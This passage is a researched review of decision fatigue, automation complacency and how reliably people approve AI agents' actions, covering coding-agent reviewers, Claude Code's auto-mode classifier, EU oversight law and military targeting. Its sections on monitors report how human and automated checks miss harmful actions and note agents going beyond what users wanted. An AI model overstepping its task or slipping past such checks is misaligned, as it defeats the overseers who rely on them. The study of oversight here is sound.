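The researchers had decided in advance to treat a factor of 10 as conclusive, and all four tests easily met that threshold. Call length and the share of cases in which nurses consulted someone else hardly changed either.

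A less careful study of the same records could have found the opposite by attributing higher urgency ratings later in the day to growing fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3 percent around 6 p.m. and 21.1 percent around midnight. But ordinary clinics close in the evening, so the people who call then are probably sicker or have nowhere else to go.

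The Bayes factors make the evidence look stronger than it is. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with an assumed range of effect sizes. Here that range was extremely broad and gave weight even to differences of ten levels on a five-level scale. With a range that broad, any small effect counts as evidence for no effect. If the range were instead centered around 0.2, the size the study set out to detect, the Bayes factor for urgency in the shift comparison would be close to 1, which favors neither hypothesis. The estimated effect on urgency is also in the predicted direction, and is equivalent to nurses rating about one call in 14 a level higher late in the shift.

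The intervals are more informative. In the shift comparison, the largest plausible effect on urgency is equivalent to raising one call in seven by one level, and the largest on defaults would raise their share from about 50 percent to 55. In the break comparison, both estimates are in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce. The study is strong evidence against a large effect, like the one the surgeons seemed to show, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

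The study also doesn't show whether tired nurses make more mistakes. The researchers didn't know which ratings were correct, and if fatigue made nurses rate some calls too high and others too low, the average could stay the same. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt, and the morning group had already had lunch and perhaps a shorter break. Software guided the nurses through each patient's symptoms, which may have kept their judgments steady. Someone who makes hundreds of judgments without that help might do worse.

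### Past decisions and present workload

A doctor at the end of a busy afternoon has made many decisions and may also have six patients waiting. Studies that compare early and late hours often don't separate the effect of past decisions from the pressure of waiting patients. The two problems call for different remedies, because a break might help a doctor worn out by earlier decisions but would do little for one who returns to the same six patients.

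In *Thinking versus Doing* (2026), Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues studied doctors' current workload in the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They predicted how much work each case would involve from information available at the patient's arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. They added up these predictions for all the other patients a doctor had been treating in the previous 90 minutes. Patients arrive unpredictably, and the department assigns them to doctors almost at random, so the same doctor sees similar patients under light and heavy loads. They also accounted for the time of day, the time within the shift and the doctor's workload before those 90 minutes.

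In the busiest fifth of situations, doctors ordered 9 percent more diagnostic tests in their first set of orders than in the quietest fifth. They ordered 19 percent more of the common tests but 16 percent fewer of the rarer ones, which tend to answer a more specific question. They also spent 23 percent less time editing the patient's notes. Medication orders, which need less thought, did not change with workload.

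The effect on hospital admissions was larger. Doctors were 28 percent more likely to admit a patient when their workload was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. A doctor who would admit 25 of 100 patients at the quietest times would admit 32 of them at the busiest. The extra patients were healthier than those whom doctors usually admitted, and the share of patients who came back within 30 days did not change. Busy doctors seem to have chosen admission as the safe option when they had not worked out what was wrong.

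Decision fatigue predicts this kind of behavior, but accumulated decisions are not the main explanation here, because the comparison holds the stage of the shift and the earlier workload constant. The comparison also doesn't prove that the doctors' minds were overloaded, since they may have had too little time to examine each patient. The remedy for a hospital could be much the same whether the doctors lacked time or were overloaded. Handel and colleagues calculate that spreading demanding patients more evenly among the doctors on duty would reduce both tests and admissions.

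The study did not test decision fatigue, so a long run of earlier decisions could still have an effect of its own. But together with the Swedish results, it suggests that researchers who found worse decisions late in the day may sometimes have been measuring the effect of a backlog. The Swedish nurses took one call at a time from a shared queue, so nurses near the end of a shift had no more calls waiting for them than nurses who had just arrived.

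### Crews who judge targets

The main reviews of decision fatigue contain no direct evidence about drone crews. Choudhury and Saravanan included 23 studies, of which 13 concerned healthcare, five finance and two the courts. None concerned military work. The 2025 review by Maier and colleagues covers only healthcare. There may be a relevant military study that uses another term for decision fatigue, but these reviews give no basis for saying that crews judge targets less well after making many decisions.

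The closest evidence, the Florida drone simulation, gives decision fatigue little support. The students' accuracy on the tanks recovered in the last 15 minutes, when it should have been worst if each judgment had worn them down. They also did not become more likely to accept the software's recommendations over time, although that was the easiest response. Still, a late burst of effort could have hidden some fatigue, and 60 tank images in two hours is a light load for an image analyst.

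Research on other work doesn't show which choice a tired crew would favor. For a parole judge, the easy answer is to refuse. For a crew watching a house, it may be to keep watching and put off the decision, which would make a mistaken strike less likely but could let a real target leave. If software has already marked someone as hostile, the easy answer may be to agree. The same question arises when a person approves a long series of actions that an AI system proposes. Anyone who predicts decision fatigue in such work has to say beforehand which answer is easy, as the Swedish researchers did.

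The number of decisions also differs greatly between jobs. A sensor operator on a quiet surveillance mission may make few difficult decisions in a shift, so lapses in attention and sleepiness are more likely than decision fatigue to cause a missed event. An analyst who checks images one after another is more likely to experience decision fatigue.

An organization that employs image analysts could test this much as Andersson and colleagues did. It could send the same mix of images, including some with known targets, to analysts who have just started a shift and to others near the end of one, at the same hour and pace. Counting hits and false alarms would show whether the tired analysts were less accurate or only more reluctant to report a target. To separate the effect of the number of decisions from that of the hours worked, some analysts would need to judge many more images than others over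 the same period before everyone took the same test.

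## Do people notice when automation fails?

For people who supervise reliable automation, failing to notice when it goes wrong is a greater danger than decision fatigue. Experienced operators can miss important events within minutes of starting work, so a decline in vigilance over time can't be the whole explanation. Attention to other tasks seems to matter more, especially once people have stopped expecting trouble.

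### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human operator more important. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who often have to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that nobody can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

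The half-hour limit is too strict, given how little accuracy falls among baggage screeners and mammogram readers. But Bainbridge's second argument doesn't depend on that limit. If a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check each step and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. People who approve the actions of AI agents face the same difficulty.

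Automation also takes away the practice operators need in order to step in. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but someone out of practice tends to overshoot and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own correction. Operators who step in also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

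Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She also recommended that automatic systems fail in obvious ways, because a controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak can hide it until it is too large to control. She thought that only a reliable automatic response would be adequate for failures that develop within seconds.

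### The complacency experiments

*Ironies of Automation* reported no measurements of how often people miss failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported measurements from two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

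In that experiment, 24 adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for them. In every ten-minute block, the gauges went wrong 16 times. The software usually corrected the problem and showed a red light. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

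For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 problems in every block for half of this group, and nine for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Both groups had an average of 4.5 problems per block left to catch, so any difference between them had to come from the pattern of failures.

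The two groups performed about equally well in the first block. After that, people whose automation varied in reliability did significantly better in every block, and after the fourth they were catching more than 80 percent of the failures. People whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch few of them. In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the automation off, leaving all 16 problems per block to the participants. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the other group.

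A vigilance decrement can't explain this difference, because both groups had worked for the same length of time and one of them had improved. The researchers proposed that people who see a machine behave consistently soon make up their minds about it and stop checking.

It is less clear that the participants expected few failures. People whose software missed seven problems per block did no better than people whose software missed two, although they had much more reason to be suspicious. If the groups were of equal size, only six people worked at each constant level, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks while still supervising the automation, so some of the apparent complacency may have been participants following instructions.

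In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. Constant reliability therefore made detection worse only when people had other tasks to attend to.

Software that misses one problem in eight is far less reliable than an autopilot. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real automation with a system that failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People with other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late. Either a vigilance decrement or growing trust could explain this, because by then people had spent longer on the task and had also watched the automation work correctly for longer.

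### When is it sensible to check less?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency comes mainly from how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift attention toward the manual tasks. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not prevent it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove anyone was complacent. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, and should look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

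The gauge experiment can illustrate the objection. With two uncorrected problems per ten-minute block, each lasting ten seconds, a gauge needs attention for 20 seconds out of 600. A glance at a random moment would find a problem one time in 30. With seven problems per block, it would find one about one time in nine. The glance is worthwhile if:

chance of finding a failure × cost of missing it > cost of looking

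At the higher reliability, missing a problem would have to be more than 30 times as bad as briefly neglecting the joystick. For a machine that fails for ten seconds once in 1,000 hours, the figure would be 360,000. By the same logic, a baggage screener can reasonably require stronger evidence before reporting a threat when threats are rare.

Even sensible checking will miss some failures. Someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds will catch only about a third of the problems that last ten seconds. It would be unfair to blame that person for inattention if their other tasks needed the rest of their time.

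The objection is convincing as a criticism of the word "complacency", but it makes human monitoring look less dependable. If an operator is right to look away from a reliable machine, asking them to be more conscientious won't help much. Whether looking away is right also depends on whose interests count, because a missed failure may harm a passenger or a pedestrian far more than it harms the monitor, who bears all the tedium of looking.

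### Airline pilots who monitor a colleague

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty indicator light while their aircraft slowly descended into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by assigning one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested how well this arrangement works with 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. In a realistic simulator, each pilot monitored three flight segments of about 16 minutes each and had to call out when the aircraft approached or left certain altitudes. A colleague flew, sometimes with a lot of automation and sometimes by hand.

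The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made them all. Altitude callouts are a routine part of every flight, so these experienced pilots must have expected them and missed them for some other reason.

Distraction had the clearest effect. Pilots made 82 percent of the callouts when they were free to monitor, but 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment as a callout came due. Most of these activities, such as answering air traffic control, were part of the job.

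The evidence about daydreaming is weaker. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36 percent of the answers concerned something other than the flight. During arrivals, when one callout followed another, pilots made 68 percent of callouts if they next reported a wandering mind and 91 percent if they did not. During approaches, which left more gaps between callouts, the pattern reversed, and pilots made 92 percent if they next reported a wandering mind and 70 percent if they did not. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved their daydreams for the gaps. That is plausible, but they had not predicted it, and one of the four percentages is based on only 13 callouts.

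The researchers also linked wandering thoughts to 14 of the 35 misses, or 40 percent. Such thoughts came up almost as often overall, in 36 percent of all answers, so many of those misses might have happened anyway. Distraction was present at 43 percent of the misses but only 19 percent of all the callouts for which they recorded the pilots' activity.

The paper's subtitle lists diligence as a third source of failure, meaning that steady watching eventually wears people out. The researchers found no sign of this in their experiment. Performance did not fall significantly from the first callout in a segment to the third, and they attributed none of the misses to depletion. But there were fewer than 50 callouts at each position, so they could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points, and the segments were short. The claim that diligence also fails comes from earlier laboratory work.

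The monitoring role itself may encourage people to disengage. On highly automated flights, pilots reported off-task thoughts 21 percent of the time as the flying pilot and 41 percent as the monitoring pilot, although both roles mostly involved watching the automation. Another count in the paper puts the monitoring figure at 33 percent, which would make the difference smaller. The flying pilot's workload did not significantly affect how often the monitoring pilot had off-task thoughts.

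### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually precise account of what the employee was doing when the automation failed.

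| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and doesn't predict that she will cross | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back its response for one second | Looks up at about this time |
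| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

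A decline in vigilance over time is a poor explanation for the operator's inattention. She had put the phone in place before the drive began, and the show played throughout the trip. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. She was then on the same stretch where the crash happened on the next lap. The investigators also ruled out fatigue.

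The NTSB called the Uber safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She probably expected the car to handle the route, since Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But the recordings are much better evidence of where her attention went than of why. Investigators couldn't observe what she would have done in a less reliable car, and drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too.

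About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At the crash site, the warning came a fifth of a second before impact. Someone who responds promptly to alarms may therefore be no protection against a failure that the system doesn't detect.

Uber had also removed most of the other safeguards. Five months earlier it had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at video from the operator-facing cameras. It had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. These results support Bainbridge's view that failures that leave only seconds to act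 call for an automatic response, whereas Uber relied on the operator.

### Failures that develop slowly

The NTSB blamed inattention and overreliance on automation, among other causes, for crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. In both cars, the driver was supposed to supervise a system that steered and kept a distance from other traffic. Attention may also decline over a long drive, as the earlier study of passive fatigue suggests, but that study's detection test doesn't show whether drivers would have noticed the car itself making a mistake.

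Automation can also become less accurate without failing outright. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 analysis of an experiment with 60 people, examined how large a drop in reliability they needed to see before reporting a problem. The aid started out either 75 or 90 percent reliable and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. People were more likely to report a failure when the drop was larger and when they had watched for longer, up to 100 trials. They reported small drops less often when the aid had started at 90 percent.

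High initial reliability may have made people too trusting, or people may have been too quick to call the 75 percent aid broken, since it made many mistakes even when its reliability had not changed. Reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss of reliability in the 90 percent condition, which suggests that people there were better at telling whether a loss had occurred.

Small drops in reliability are hard for anyone to detect. Over 100 trials, an aid that is 90 percent reliable makes ten mistakes on average, but quite often makes 13 by chance. If its reliability drops to 85 percent, it makes 15 on average. Even an observer who counted every mistake couldn't be confident after 100 trials that the aid had become worse. Someone supervising a car or a drone often doesn't learn which of its decisions were wrong.

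### Separating the causes

An operator may miss a failure because their attention has declined during the watch, because they don't expect one, or because they are attending to something else. These causes can combine. Someone who trusts the automation is more willing to answer a message, and a long, quiet watch gives them time to build up trust and get bored.

| Evidence | Decline over time | Low expectation of failure | Attention to another task |
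|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and varying reliability (1993) | Can't explain the difference between groups | Likely, but the number of failures made no clear difference | Isolated by having some people only monitor |
| Single failure, early or late (1996) | Mixed with growing trust | Mixed with time on task | Not isolated by the timing of the failure |
| Airline pilots (2015) | No sign of it in 16 minutes | Unlikely, because callouts were routine | Strongly linked to misses, but not assigned at random |
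| Tempe crash (2018) | Unlikely | Probable, but not tested | Recorded on video |

The second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues most clearly separates the effect of other tasks from that of monitoring itself. When participants had no other tasks, the misses largely disappeared. This doesn't show that a person with nothing else to do would monitor a nearly perfect system well, because the participants still saw failures every few minutes. People left alone with a quiet display also find other things to do, as participants in the MIT drone simulation did.

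An experimenter could separate the effect of time on watch from the effect of trust by giving everyone the same long experience of reliable automation on one day and bringing them back on another. The automation would then fail once, five minutes into the watch for some people and an hour in for others. Half of each group would have a second task. The experimenter could also vary how much people expect a failure by showing one to some of them shortly before the watch.

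Recording eye movements would help explain why operators miss failures. An operator who never looked at the failing gauge was attending to something else, and an alarm might help. One who looked straight at it and did nothing either didn't take in the reading or judged it normal, and may need a clearer display or more practice in recognizing failures.

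## How reliable is human approval of what AI systems do?

People who supervise an AI system often approve its actions one at a time. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to plan the next one. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can require its user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Other agents finish a whole piece of work, such as a change to a website's code, and a person reviews it before it goes into use. Recent studies have begun to measure how many mistakes these people catch, and so far they have found that people miss many of them.

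### How approving differs from watching

Approving an agent's actions resembles Mackworth's clock test in that harmful actions are rare and the reviewer doesn't control when one will come. But as with X-ray images and mammograms, a request stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so a brief lapse of attention does no harm in itself. The danger is that the reviewer will approve requests without reading them.

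An AI agent's mistakes are also harder to recognize than the double jump of a pointer in a vigilance test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the file contains. When an agent hands over finished work, its errors are often plausible and well written, so the reviewer has to work out what a correct answer would look like. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased programmers' workload when they read code, whatever their experience. The paper attributes this to their having to understand the code and also check the AI's account of it.

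The reviewer is often the same person who gave the agent the job and wants it done. Every refusal delays their work, while the harm from a wrong approval may appear much later or fall on somebody else. This encourages reviewers to report a problem only when the evidence for it is strong. A long run of approvals could also cause decision fatigue, though the evidence for that effect in other jobs is weak.

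### Errors that look fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people oversee an agent when they work with it repeatedly. Their 36 participants each did six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in another, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the third. The researchers told participants at the start that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

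Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In most of these failures, participants had done some checking. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but what they did was often too general to reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Tests like this produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those, participants didn't realize what the evidence meant.

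The hit rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, although heart and breathing measurements suggested that participants' arousal was gradually falling during the session. This doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, because the session had only six tasks and participants saw between rounds how their solutions had done. One participant said afterward that a failure had made them suspect a trap. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. If defects are much rarer at work, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them, as baggage screeners and radiologists do when targets are rare.

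Skill seemed to matter. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, compared with 17 percent for the six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Taking longer may have helped them catch defects, but fixing a defect also takes time.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people briefly more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. But participants caught roughly 40 percent of silent defects when they had not yet seen an obvious one in that round, so 50 percent is only a small improvement. The gap is large mainly because of the one-in-11 result, which comes from six people. It isn't clear why a failure followed by a success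 would make anyone less careful than they were to begin with, so chance may explain much of the gap.

### Approval over a session and over months

A much larger test did find a decline within a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who answered an agent's permission requests while doing coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

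The overall hit rate is alarming, but the size of the decline is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If careless testers approved requests faster, they would have been more likely to reach 50, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate, so the cause of any decline is unclear.

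Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3 percent of permission requests. Someone who refused 3 percent of requests at random would stop 3 percent of the dangerous ones, so testers late in a session may have done little better than chance. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer protecting a company's main database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

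Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of requests and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because if only 1 percent of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

Many people turn the requests off, which is better evidence that they tire of them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when rushed. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust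 in the agent.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how reviewing changed over several months among 400 people. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's shared code) from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

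Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to the agents and inspected their work less. But the agents also received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. The fall in comments fits either explanation, because better code needs fewer comments. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a request spent waiting, so it doesn't measure reading time. Even if reviewers did inspect the work less, a change over months is not a vigilance decrement.

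### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A good overseer needs attention, judgment and knowledge of the work. Someone who delegates the work gets less practice at it, loses track of what the agent is doing and relies more on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

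The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train the next system. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favor that kind of output even when the agent's actions are wrong.

Little of the evidence for this argument comes from people who oversee AI agents. Much of it comes from older research on automation, including Bainbridge's, or from research on people who use chatbots for writing and advice. For example, the early evidence of reduced brain connectivity cited in the paper comes from people who wrote essays with a language model. Research on programmers does describe the shortcuts, and some programmers have complained about how dull the work is. But the feedback loop is a hypothesis, because the paper's main text describes no experiment that tested how well the same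 people caught agents' errors before and after months of overseeing them.

Anthropic's test is consistent with people becoming less careful within a session, and the study of pull requests is consistent with a slower change over months, but neither shows that people lost any skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used AI agents caught about as many silent defects as people who seldom did. That is weak evidence against lasting harm, because the experiment was small and participants rated their own experience with agents.

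Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because authorizing a series of actions is harder than judging a search result and agents are changing too quickly for users to keep up. The higher hit rate in the second round of the programming experiment suggests that people can improve quickly when they find out what they missed, but at work they often don't find out.

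### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1 percent of them, or 20, are harmful. If the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches fell from 90 to 80 percent, the number that go ahead would double from two a day to four. Falls of ten percentage points are common in laboratory vigilance tasks.

Even these hit rates are optimistic. A reviewer would miss about ten of the 20 at the 51 percent hit rate that participants reached in the second round of the programming experiment, and about 17 at the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers reached. A reviewer who read all 2,000 requests in eight hours would have only 14 seconds for each. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that oversight can become saturated before people can intervene.

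An organization could require a second reviewer to approve every action too. If each reviewer misses a share m of the harmful actions, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same actions.

| Harmful actions missed per day | One reviewer | Two reviewers, independent errors | Two reviewers, correlation of 0.5 |
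|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches 90% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Each catches 80% | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of problems will together catch more than one reviewer who catches 90 percent, provided their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches fewer problems than the single reviewer while using twice the staff.

Two reviewers are likely to miss some of the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone to see. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the hit rate for individual silent defects ranged from 8 to 75 percent. If half of an agent's errors were like the hardest of these and half like the easiest, the correlation between two reviewers' misses would be about 0.46, even if they never spoke to each other. A real mix would probably be less extreme. But reviewers who have had the same training, or who read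 the same reassuring summary from the agent, could miss more of the same errors.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If one reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of the 1,980 harmless actions, 99 are refused each day. Two reviewers with independent errors would together refuse 193, and users waiting for those actions may look for a way to turn the reviews off.

### What European law requires

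The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers systems which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

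- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum hit rate, a maximum number of decisions per hour or a limit on the length of a watch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (which fatigue can impair) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. Its requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" might still rule out a job that gives a reviewer 14 seconds per action, but that is open to interpretation.

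Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks should make the reviewers' errors more independent, although two people can still make the same mistake about a blurred photograph. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

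None of these duties applies yet. They start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028, for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. These dates cover the oversight article, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The regulation that postponed the rules took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

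### The pace of target approval

The US military uses an AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to find and propose targets that people are responsible for approving. Maven labels possible targets in satellite and drone images and suggests which aircraft or weapons could strike them. Human analysts still have to check the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

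A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to review each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes a former US official who called the time for review "exceedingly small", but the article gives no measurement. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said people always make the final decision to strike.

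One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined in April to comment on Maven's performance in the war. None of these accounts attributes the strike to tired reviewers, and a fast pace alone isn't evidence that reviewers were fatigued.

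### Can oversight be designed to work?

People who think human oversight can work mostly propose asking less of the reviewer. In workshops that Faas and colleagues held, experts had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers describe how these approaches felt to the experts, which doesn't establish that selective checking catches more errors.

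Approving one plan instead of every step also reduces the number of decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan just because they want something different. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond the task it was given.

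Letting an agent do more without asking saves effort but removes a safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that current methods either accept the loss of that safeguard or rely on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage.

Anthropic's auto mode instead uses software to check potentially harmful actions. It blocks those it classifies as dangerous and prompts the user if the agent is blocked repeatedly. In the study of 1,053 testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall during long sessions. It let 116 dangerous commands through, of which the testers had refused only six. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both the person and the software would have raised the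 share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The software did somewhat worse on actions from real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

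At those rates, a pre-check on the 2,000 daily actions would miss three or four of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly block about eight harmless ones. A person could examine the 25 or so blocked actions properly, which is much more reasonable than reading all 2,000. But that person would never see the harmful actions the software allowed.

Random sampling can find harmful actions that the pre-check allowed, but only slowly. A reviewer who checked 100 of the allowed actions each day and recognized every harmful one would find about one every six days. Sampling can therefore show whether the pre-check is getting worse, but it can't prevent most of the harm.

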